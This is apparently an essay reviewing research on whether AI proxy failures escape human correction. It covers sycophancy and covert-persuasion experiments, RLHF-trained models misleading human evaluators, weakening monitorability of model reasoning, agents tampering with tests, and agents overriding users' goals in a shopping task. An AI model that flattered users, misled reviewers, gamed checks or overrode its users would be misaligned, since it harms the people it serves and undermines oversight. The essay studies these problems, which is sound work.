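In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how common sycophancy is. They gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time. This selection would make any judge who sometimes disagreed with the forum look lenient, but 51% is a lot of disagreement. The tests took place between March and August 2025, according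 to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), so the rates may not hold for the models of late 2026.

They then tested the effect on people. In one experiment, 800 Americans discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had told the chatbot to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified. In two other experiments, about 1,600 people in total imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read a single reply.

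| Effect of the flattering chatbot, compared with the critical one | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | up 43% to 62% | up 25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | down 21% to 28% | down 10% |
| Rating of the answer's quality | up 9% to 15% | up 9% |

People were also about 13% more inclined to use the flattering chatbot again, and they trusted it more. They called it "objective" and "fair" about as often as others called the critical one that. Readers rated the same text lower when the researchers labelled it as coming from an AI rather than a person, but it influenced them just as much. General distrust of AI therefore seems to offer little protection.

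The comparison included no neutral chatbot, so some of the preference may be a dislike of being scolded. Nobody knew who had been at fault in the 800 personal conflicts, and where the participant had been in the right, the critical chatbot was the misleading one. The forum had already judged who was at fault in the imagined disputes, but participants there were only pretending to be involved. All three experiments measured what people said or wrote shortly after one exchange, not how their relationships fared.

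Sycophancy at least resembles something users want. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested plain deception. In four experiments with 3,996 Americans, AI models argued for or against a conspiracy theory that each participant was unsure about. Participants who heard the AI argue for the conspiracy found it more informative, and trusted AI more afterwards, than those who heard it argue against one. A later correction reversed the damage, so participants could recognise the truth once they were given it, but their ratings of the conversation would not have alerted anyone that they needed correcting.

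*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could distort the user's view of reality or in which the user left moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 76,000 cases.

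Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Approval was above average in conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these kinds, and in those where users had visibly adopted a false belief. It was well below average where users expressed regret ("It wasn't me" was a typical reaction) after acting on the chatbot's advice, for example by sending a message it had drafted.

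So users objected when they saw a bad result, as they would with an experience good, and approved when they saw none. Part of this is true almost by definition, because the researchers often identified the users who objected by their expressions of regret, so the finding about false beliefs is more informative. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief were also more common in the main sample (0.048% of conversations) than signs of a regretted action (0.018%), though both figures miss users who did not mention the belief or the regret in the same chat.

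Ratings by volunteers can't show how the same people would have rated a better answer, and a risk of distortion is not the same as harm. Users' approval also may not pass straight into training. Sharma and colleagues took 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into taking over the user's judgement and had Claude write 32 answers to each. They then used a preference model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer, to score the answers. Selecting the answers it scored highest did little to raise or lower the share of bad answers.

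### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

If users can't tell when a chatbot is misleading them, a company might be able to change millions of opinions without anyone noticing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, and the result supports the critics of the slow failure story.

Researchers built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it. After four weeks of normal use, one group's chatbot began to argue covertly against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups kept the normal chatbot, but at the end one of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly against their view. If the survey answers were votes on a basic income of $1,500 a month, eight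 weeks of covert persuasion would have changed about 1% of the votes, compared with 21% for the single open conversation.

The main reason was that basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the first group's conversations, although the researchers had picked a topic related to jobs and money and added features to encourage economic questions. Four in ten people in the group never saw it mentioned. Those who did changed their minds only slightly, perhaps because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

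Timing explains a little of the gap, since the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately after it. Covert persuasion had about three times its average effect on people whose chats had included an opportunity to raise the subject in the last 24 hours, but this was still under a third of the open conversation's effect.

Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased and more intent on persuading them, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But these differences were small. For persuasive intent, the gap was about 0.13 of a point on a five-point scale, or 0.128 standard deviations. If the ratings are normally distributed, a random user of the covert chatbot would give a higher rating for persuasive intent than a random user of the normal one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers could detect this difference because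 they had a comparison group using an honest chatbot, which an ordinary user doesn't have. Trust in the platform and the number of messages people sent hardly changed, so a company watching those figures might have seen nothing wrong.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds that AI models now out-argue champion debaters in experiments, but that there is no sign of them swaying the public in real life, even though every political campaign and intelligence agency can use them. This is good evidence against very large effects, which somebody would probably have noticed, but weaker evidence against effects of a point or two.

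The experiment should lower anyone's estimate of how easily a chatbot can push users towards a view they don't hold. It is less relevant to sycophancy, where opportunities are common because the user brings the quarrel or the suspicion and the chatbot only has to agree. A company has to plan covert persuasion, but a system trained on users' approval could drift towards sycophancy without anyone planning it, and across every subject at once.

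Velez and colleagues also point out, in the critics' favor, that covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes, so outsiders can look for it by sending the same questions repeatedly and comparing the answers. This is much easier than auditing dentists. Cheng and colleagues needed only a set of old forum posts to measure the sycophancy of 11 models already in wide use. Users may not notice the harm themselves, but harm from AI is unusually easy for others to detect if they know what to look for.

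### Legible and illegible problems

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai applies a similar distinction to the people who decide whether to release an AI system. Wei Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can recognise and understand it, which makes them unlikely to allow a release while it looks unsolved. They may well release a system with an unsolved illegible problem, because such a problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Wei Dai treats legibility as a matter of degree and uses two categories for simplicity.

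Suppose a system has one legible problem and one illegible problem. Solving the legible one removes the reason to delay release, so the system comes out sooner and there is less time to deal with the illegible one. Wei Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems may do little to prevent catastrophe, or may even do harm, and that researchers should work on illegible problems or try to make them legible.

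A company that fixes every problem its users and managers can see will look safer each year, even if the problems they can't see are growing. But the argument depends on leaders holding back when they understand a problem, which their incentives may not favour. It also treats the two kinds of work as more separate than they are, since research on a visible problem often produces the measurements that reveal a hidden one. Sycophancy, for example, became much easier to see within about a year, through studies like those above and OpenAI's withdrawal of an overly flattering version of ChatGPT in 2025.

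A critic may also object that anyone can claim there are dangers nobody has noticed. Ecologists face a similar difficulty when they count fish they can't see, and their method suggests a partial answer. Suppose users' complaints identify 40 harmful conversations in a large sample, and reviewers working separately find 50, of which 10 are also among the 40. The reviewers have caught a quarter of the cases that users complained about. If they catch a quarter of all cases, the total is

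N ≈ (40 × 50) / 10 = 200

The two checks together have found 80 cases, which leaves about 120 that neither has found. This gives a numerical estimate of unnoticed harm, which people can test by searching more thoroughly.

The estimate assumes that the two checks are independent. If the flattery that convinces users also convinces reviewers, both will miss the same cases and the true total will be higher than 200. One way to test this is to plant known cases of flattery in the sample, as the economists planted known faults in computers. Reviewers who find 90 out of 100 planted cases are probably a useful second measure, but if they find only 20, their failure to flag other answers is weak evidence that those answers are free of flattery.

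## Whether experts can still check the work

Planted faults can test reviewers only on faults that someone already knows how to recognise. Correcting other faults depends on evaluative capacity, which is people's ability to tell good work from work that only looks good, using whatever tools they have. AI could weaken this ability by producing work too complex to judge or too plentiful to review, or by leaving people out of practice.

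These problems need different remedies. If people check a share c of the work, and each check catches a bad piece with probability h, the share of bad work they catch is

K = c × h

Reviewers catch a smaller share of the faults in complex work. When there is more work, they check a smaller share of it, and they may also miss more faults in what they check if they hurry. People who lack practice become worse at finding faults without AI, and nobody may notice until the AI is wrong or unavailable. If reviewers check 90% of the work and catch 70% of the faults in what they check, they catch 63% of all faults. Hiring more of the same reviewers can raise that to 70% at most, while better tools or training could raise it to 90%.

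### Work that is too complex to judge

Many developers train models on human approval, or on the output of a program that predicts it. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how this training affects people's ability to judge a model's answers. They trained models to answer questions about long texts and to solve programming problems, then gave people a few minutes to decide whether each answer was correct and checked their decisions against the known right answers. Training made the models better at convincing people but not at the tasks, and people's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems.

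A higher rate of false acceptance makes approval less informative. Let p be the share of answers that are right, t the chance that people approve a right answer and f the chance that they approve a wrong one. The probability that an approved answer is right is then

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose half the answers are right, and people approve 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. An approved answer is then right 67% of the time. If people instead approve 60% of the wrong answers, this falls to 57%, even though they approve more answers in total.

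In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models only for correct answers. Correctness improved and the misleading side effects were smaller, so the original reward was mainly at fault. But human approval rose only slightly, and in some cases fell. The reading model was not rewarded for explaining its answers well, and evaluators who found its explanations unconvincing often marked the answer "unsure". A company that measured only approval would have seen little benefit from switching to the better reward.

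The size of the effect is now mostly of historical interest. The models date from 2024, and a reviewer with a whole day and a computer to run the programs would have caught more errors than one with a few minutes. The mechanism still matters wherever people reward work they can't fully check, and it adds to the problem of users who prefer flattery.

Reviewers who can't judge a result may still be able to judge how the AI reached it. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers often have a second model check both the reasoning and the actions for signs of trouble. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, has tracked how well this works in its tests of new models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening,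 some faster than the institute expected. Visible reasoning is therefore becoming a weaker guide to what a model is doing.

This trend supports the pessimists' view. Christiano expected that by the time things had gone badly wrong, seeing the problem would require understanding "complicated facts about the situation that are beyond human comprehension". The institute's findings don't show that people have reached that point. Monitors can still watch what an agent does, and researchers outside the companies measured and published the decline.

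### More work than people can review

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which a colleague normally reads before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time output per person had roughly doubled.

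This was a public target based on a proxy, so the researchers checked whether developers were gaming it. The easiest way would have been to split the same work into smaller pull requests, but the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the gain linked to AI use. The developers were producing more code, but these checks don't show how useful it was.

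The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The change is larger in absolute numbers. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 by the end of the period. The number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase. People were still reviewing more than before, since the number with a human comment rose from about 39 to about 65, but the number without one grew much faster.

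Despite this, reverts (pull requests that undo an earlier change) fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. After an AI-written change was merged, its author was also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. This supports the critics, because if the lost human reviews had been catching many serious and obvious faults, reverts should have risen.

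But a revert requires someone to notice the fault. If b is the share of changes that are bad and v the chance that somebody notices a bad one and undoes it, the revert share is

r = b × v

If b rises from 4% to 8% while v falls from 50% to 25%, r stays at 2%. Less human review could plausibly cause both changes. Reverts are a good sign of code that breaks something quickly and visibly, but they miss security holes nobody has found yet and working code that nobody will understand when it needs changing in two years.

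Reviewers were still checking AI-written code. Compared with other pull requests by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. Human scrutiny still decreased across the company, and by the end about 90% of pull requests were AI-written.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found a similar pattern in 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter from open-source AI projects. Human review tended to decline as signs of AI automation increased, and reviewers left fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of code. The review rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-written changes than for others, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors accounted for much of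 it.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured output at later stages of software production, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. Coding activity, counted in saved changes, rose by up to 180% with the most autonomous AI tools. According to MIT Sloan, this led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases (versions made available to users). The number of new apps in four large app marketplaces rose moderately, but total app usage did not.

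| Outcome | Change | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests per developer | Doubled | How much code gets into the product | Whether the code is any good |
| Share of pull requests that are reverts | Fell slightly | Faults that someone notices and undoes | Hidden faults, and code that is hard to maintain |
| Releases | Up 30% | How much work reaches users | Whether anyone checked it, and whether users want it |
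| Total app usage | No increase | Whether people use more software overall | Better software that people use for the same amount of time |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shortfall in releases to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a lack of the other. In a standard economic formula with this elasticity and equal weights for AI effort A and human effort H, output is

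Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI effort (A) and human effort both start at 1, raising A to 2.8, a 180% increase, raises output by only 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise output by no more than 26% if human effort stayed the same. The equal weights are only illustrative, but the example shows how a huge increase in code can produce a modest increase in releases.

This gives some support to critics of the slow failure story, because work still doesn't reach users until people have done their part. Some of that part is probably checking, though it also includes design, testing and deciding what to build. But firms want to remove bottlenecks, including human ones. The company in He and colleagues' study did so by letting more of its work bypass human reviewers, and its main measure of success recorded only the gain in speed.

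A survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) does not support the idea that automated review, the obvious remedy, solves the problem of volume. Interviews suggested that teams adopt AI reviewers because they already have too much to review.

Random sampling may be a better way to check a large volume of changes. If inspectors thoroughly examine 300 randomly chosen changes and find no serious fault, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all changes have one, whether there are ten thousand changes or ten million. But sampling can easily miss rare faults. If one change in a thousand could bring down a power grid, a sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including one. Sampling also doesn't help with complexity, since inspectors still have to recognise a fault when they see it.

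### Skills that people stop using

The best-known evidence that AI weakens experts' skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera. One measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues examined 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. A drop of six percentage points in three months would be alarming if AI caused it.

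The study can't establish that it did. Nobody assigned the examinations at random, so the season, a trend already under way or a change in the mix of patients could explain the drop. For example, if doctors tended to use the AI on patients more likely to have adenomas, the detection rate among the remaining patients would fall even if the doctors' skills had not changed. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences, but they could adjust only for what the clinics had recorded.

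Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) used a different design in a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before the doctors had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) at least 5 mm across.

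| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but neither group showed a clear gain or loss of skill after it was gone. The apparent lasting gain in the less experienced doctors' later rate of 36.3% disappeared almost entirely when the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

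That is reassuring, but the trial was too small to rule out a substantial loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.76 to 1.12, which corresponds to a change from 28.3% to a later rate between about 23% and 31%. A real fall to 23% would be nearly as large as the one in Poland. Several of the less experienced doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase, and one did only 14.

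Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once people go back to working without AI. That would be good news for human correction, because an institution that found a problem could rebuild its expertise before it needed it.

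All of these doctors had learned to do colonoscopies before they started using AI, though. People who train with AI from the beginning might never acquire some skills. The little evidence on this is encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI did better on measures of quality afterwards. But the study covered only six doctors and looked back at existing records.

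Colonoscopy is also an easy case in one respect, because the medical system keeps measuring detection rates, so a decline would eventually show up. Few organisations routinely measure how well their lawyers, programmers or civil servants would do without AI. They could find out by withholding AI from a random tenth of the work.

### Using AI to check

People have to check AI's work, but in some fields they also use AI to improve their own reasoning, as Rohin Shah expected in 2019.

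In mathematics, the classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by around 100 mathematicians, and very few people could check all of it. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math published a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines in 24 days.

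In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found errors in the published mathematics. Most were minor, such as misprints or missing assumptions, but 34 departures from the published record were serious enough to need resolving. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where they found a problem in a published argument and used a different argument instead. The classification theorem as a whole still holds, and mathematicians now have better grounds for believing it.

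Complexity and volume mattered little here because nobody has to read the 43.1 million lines. A person still has to trust Lean's core program and check that the definitions and the final statement mean what mathematicians intend, since Lean can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. That check requires human judgement, but on far less text.

Nobody can write such a proof in breast screening, but in a Swedish trial AI improved the checking and reduced the volume problem. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI support. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports that radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists working without it, and raised no more false alarms. Earlier results showed that AI cut the radiologists'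 reading workload by 44%.

The trial could show this because cancers missed at screening tend to show up later. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group. That difference was not statistically significant, so it doesn't prove that AI prevented any late diagnoses. But it does count against the worry that finding extra cancers at screening meant missing others.

Results are much less encouraging for AI safety research itself. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge proposals for such research. Nobody knows in advance which proposals will turn out best, so the models were given 92 pairs and had to pick the proposal in each that experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol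 scored close to chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. A model guessing at random would reach 60% about 4% of the time, and 60% was the best result among several models, so it is weak evidence of any ability. However, Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap, though the scores of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that being good at other tasks may not be enough.

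When the researchers first gave their opinions, their estimated agreement was only 53%. It rose to 68% after they discussed their differences and the team kept only strongly held judgements, and to 77% after the team also dropped pairs with similar scores. Some of the initial disagreement came from misreading, which discussion can fix, but some was about whether a technique would work. The test therefore covers the cases on which experts agree most. Even there, it measures agreement with experts and not whether they are right, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks when it disagreed with them.

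AI does much better at safety research when there is something to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten faults that public tests can already detect, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods reduced these faults significantly. This matches the slow failure story's prediction of fast progress on measurable problems and slow progress on deciding which problems matter, but it doesn't show that the imbalance will last.

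### When the right answer becomes available

How far AI weakens or strengthens checking depends heavily on when people can find out whether an answer was right.

For some tasks, experts can tell immediately whether the work is correct, as with a formal proof or a program that has to produce a known result. AI will probably improve people's ability to evaluate this kind of work, even when no person could follow it. But the checks themselves can still fail. A set of software tests covers only what its writer thought of, and agents have already tampered with tests. People therefore need to keep the checks out of the agents' reach and spend their own time judging whether they test for the right thing.

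For other tasks the answer arrives later. A missed cancer grows, a bad loan goes unpaid and a faulty bridge cracks. People can correct these failures if someone keeps records and connects the result to the decision, but many more decisions may follow in the meantime. If a clinic reads 2,000 scans a month and needs two years to learn how many cancers it missed, it will have read 48,000 scans before it has the results for the first month. If it also installs a new version of the AI every six months, the results for the first version will arrive when the fifth is coming into use. Long trials then provide reliable evidence about a version no longer in use, and people have to guess how much of that evidence applies to the current one.

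Neither kind of check is available for questions such as which safety research to fund, whether a new law will make a country better governed, or whether an AI system would behave well with much more power than it has now. Expert opinion is the only standard for these questions. Wen and colleagues' experiment shows what can happen when developers train a model to win approval from people who can't verify its answers. Using other AI systems as judges doesn't solve this by itself, because someone has to know that the judges are good, and AI judges did poorly on TASTE.

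People can sometimes make such a question easier to check by separating out a part that can be answered. A research proposal could include a prediction about an experiment that takes three months, and its funders could keep a record of whose predictions came true. This takes time and money, and it works only for claims that people can test on today's systems. A proposal for controlling much more capable AI may depend on how such systems behave, which nobody can observe until they exist.

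## Whether anyone gains by correcting it

People who have found a proxy failure and can prove it still need a reason to fix it. The system's owner may earn more while the failure lasts, and someone else may bear the harm. Economists study conflicts like this as principal-agent problems, in which a principal pays an agent to act for them, as a patient pays a dentist or shareholders pay a manager. The agent usually knows more about the work than the principal, and can use that knowledge to do less, charge more or pursue its own aims.

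AI systems and the companies that sell them can both be agents in this sense. Companies lose money when customers leave or sue, but AI systems have no money to lose, so a remedy that works on one may fail on the other.

### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson replied to Christiano in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). An agent whose principal can't fully observe it may earn an agency rent, which is income above the cost of its work. Hanson took the slow failure story to mean that these rents, and the losses that go with them, would grow until people were worse off than if they had never used AI. He knew of nothing in the large economic literature on agency that supported this.

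Hanson expected losses to grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. If agents waste or keep 5% of an activity worth 100, the principal gets 95. If better agents make the activity worth 1,000 and waste or keep the same share, the principal gets 950. The principal would end up with less than 95 only if the lost share rose from 5% to more than 90%.

He also pointed out that economists' models typically assume perfectly rational agents, who are as intelligent as an agent can be, and that these agents still earn only modest rents. In the literature, agents are harder to manage when they can hide more of what they know and do, when results are noisier, when nobody else can do the same job and when they can easily coordinate with one another, but greater intelligence is not given as a reason.

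AI could change several of these factors, though, in different directions. A company can replace one copy of a model with another, or with a competitor's model, which should reduce rents. But copies of one model may also coordinate easily, and their visible reasoning is becoming a weaker guide to what they are doing. So even by Hanson's factors, AI agents could be easier or harder to manage than human ones.

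### Child monarchs

Hanson asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old who needs agents to manage their fortune or kingdom. It is far from obvious that the child would do worse with more capable agents, and Hanson suspected the child would do better.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, replied with examples of real child monarchs. Edward V of England was twelve when his protector took the throne as Richard III and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, lost his throne to his main administrator after 36 days. Armstrong argued that Hanson had looked only at economics, where strong institutions usually punish the worst betrayals. In politics, agents have often taken everything from the people they served.

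One commenter objected that a list of deposed children proves little, since ministers and generals have overthrown many adult rulers too. If they overthrew adults equally often, the gap in ability between ruler and minister made no difference, but nobody in the discussion counted how often each happened. Another commenter thought more capable agents would make good outcomes better and bad ones worse, so Hanson could be right about the average child even if the chance of a disaster rose.

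Armstrong's reply shows that Hanson's argument for modest losses depends on courts, rivals or the principal being able to punish an agent that goes too far. In the slow failure story, people gradually lose that ability, so Hanson's argument assumes part of what the two sides disagree about.

### How large a rent can get

A standard model shows where rents come from. An agent can work hard, at a cost of c to itself, or shirk at no cost. The job succeeds with probability pH if the agent works hard and pL if it shirks. The principal sees only whether the job succeeded, and can pay a bonus w for success but can't fine the agent for failure. The agent works hard only if that leaves it at least as well off as shirking:

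pH·w − c ≥ pL·w, so w ≥ c / (pH − pL)

Subtracting the cost of the work from the expected bonus gives the smallest rent that will make the agent work:

rent = pH·w − c = pL·c / (pH − pL)

*On the Optimality of One Size Fits all Contracts* (2012) describes a more general version, in which the best contract pays a bonus only for results above a threshold. The agent still earns a limited-liability rent, and the principal accepts less effort than would otherwise be ideal.

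The table uses c = 10 and pH = 0.9, and assumes that success is worth 1,000 to the principal.

| | Shirking succeeds half the time (pL = 0.5) | Shirking usually succeeds (pL = 0.85) |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus needed | 25 | 200 |
| Agency rent | 12.5 | 170 |
| Principal's expected gain if it pays the bonus | 877.5 | 720 |
| Principal's expected gain if it pays nothing and accepts shirking | 500 | 850 |

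The rent is almost fourteen times as large in the second case, although the work is no harder and the agent is no smarter. Success there is weak evidence of effort, so the principal has to offer a huge bonus to make effort worthwhile for the agent.

But a principal who knows these numbers would not offer it. Paying nothing and accepting the occasional extra failure gives an expected gain of 850. A principal who could watch the agent and pay only its costs would gain 890, so the loss is 40 rather than 170. In the first case the loss is 12.5. This is the best support for Hanson's view, because a principal who understands the situation and can turn down a bad deal limits its own losses.

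Wei Dai asked why agents competing for a job would not bid the rent away. In this model they can't, because nobody would believe an agent that offered to work for less. With a bonus of 20 in the first case, an agent would gain 8 by working and 10 by shirking, so it would shirk. An agent with enough savings could solve this problem by paying a deposit of 12.5 before starting. An AI system has no savings, but the company that sells it could pay the deposit.

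### What the agency models leave out

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson looked into whether this literature counts against the slow failure story, and consulted several economists. They concluded that it provides little evidence either way.

One reason is that the models nearly always assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Suppose the agent in the first column has a third option, gaming the measure, which costs it 2 and produces a *reported* success 95% of the time. With a bonus of 25, honest work is worth 12.5 to the agent and gaming is worth 21.75. The principal sees a success rate of 95% instead of 90%, so it has no reason to turn down the deal, and nothing in the model limits the damage any more. Increasing the bonus makes gaming even more attractive relative to honest work, because gaming earns the bonus more often.

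Carlier and Davidson also found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Results in this field depend heavily on the details of each model, so findings about human managers may not carry over to AI. The models usually assume that courts enforce contracts. Carlier and Davidson thought this assumption was safer than it looks, since people who could not enforce contracts with AI systems would soon notice and stop using them. A commenter replied that this argument assumes much of what is in dispute.

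Hanson was not persuaded. He said that people can criticize any theory in any field for its simplified assumptions, and that real principals are unaware of plenty of things too. If such ignorance often led to disaster, he argued, economists would have had good reason to model it. He also said that some models do combine a fallible principal with a perfectly rational agent, and they don't show huge extra rents. He still thought it was up to the pessimists to explain what makes AI different.

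That demand seems fair, but more theory probably won't settle the matter. The economists whom Carlier and Davidson consulted said that the result follows almost directly from assuming there is an action the principal doesn't know about. Experiments and audits are needed to find out whether real principals know what their AI systems can do.

When Carlier and Davidson asked him, Christiano replied that his story does not need unusually large rents. AI systems would gain influence through typical rents, and most of the harm would come later, when they used that influence. Agency models leave out this later harm. For example, they include what a bodyguard earns by shirking, but not the harm he does if he spends his wages on a gun and shoots his employer.

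Suppose the economy grows by 5% a year, and each year AI systems take 3% of what people still control, a modest loss of the kind Hanson expects. After 50 years people are two and a half times as rich as at the start, but they control only about 22% of the total (0.97^50 ≈ 0.22).

This calculation assumes that AI systems can own wealth and keep it for decades. Hanson thought most of the wealth that AI produces could go to its owners, much as slave owners took most of what slaves earned above subsistence. Many AI systems also stop running when a task is done, which makes saving difficult. Ben Garfinkel, another researcher, doubted the story more broadly, because people have used more proxies and pursued them harder since the Industrial Revolution, while life has generally improved. That record is evidence against the idea that proxies make people poorer, but weaker evidence against Christiano's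 clarified version, in which people get richer and still lose influence.

### When only part of the job is measured

The agent in the model above has one task. In a paper cited in Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) studied agents with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Their best-known result is that a strong reward for the measured part of a job can draw effort away from the rest. New York police officers who made minor arrests instead of pursuing long investigations were responding to this kind of reward.

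A simple version has a customer-service worker who can close cases quickly, which the employer counts, or make sure that problems are really solved, which it doesn't. Let x be the effort spent on closing cases and y the effort spent on solving problems. The employer pays r for each unit of x, and the worker's own conscience is worth m for each unit of y. If effort on one task makes effort on the other more tiring, the worker's cost might be ½(x² + y² + xy), and the worker then chooses

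x = (r − m/2) / 0.75

y = (m − r/2) / 0.75

With m = 4, and with each unit of y worth three times as much to the employer as a unit of x, raising the reward has these effects:

| Reward for closing cases (r) | Effort on closing cases | Effort on solving problems | Value to the employer, before pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 10.7 |
| 6 | 5.3 | 1.3 | 9.3 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 0 | 8.0 |

The number of closed cases triples while the value of the work falls by a quarter. The employer causes this proxy failure by paying more for what it can count. In such cases an employer may do better by paying a flat salary or by giving the measured and unmeasured tasks to different people.

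Something similar may happen in training. A language model has already learned from human writing what it means to solve a customer's problem, which is a little like the conscience in this example. Further training on the number of closed cases strengthens only the motive to close cases. A developer could use that measure sparingly, or have people decide whether a problem is solved. Neither option appeals to a company competing on the number of cases closed.

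### Rewards and punishments for AI agents

Principals have traditionally relied on incentives, monitoring and enforcement to control agents. Kolt, a legal scholar, examines how well each works on an AI agent and finds problems with all three.

Incentives work on people because people want things like money. Kolt quotes two other lawyers, Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize". A developer could build an AI agent that wanted money for itself, but this would create the conflict of interest that agency law is meant to prevent. AI agents also often cause harm because they lack competence, which a bonus can't fix.

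Kolt found only limited, though growing, evidence that current AI agents pursue their own interests. An agent can fail its user without having such interests. In a 2023 experiment by S. Phelps and R. Ranson, agents built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their user's objectives in a simple online shopping task, even though they had no income to gain from it. Because for-profit companies build the most advanced agents, an agent may also serve its developer at its user's expense, for example by using confidential information for marketing.

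Monitoring is hard for the same reasons that checking any large volume of AI work is hard. And it only identifies problems, so someone still has to act on them.

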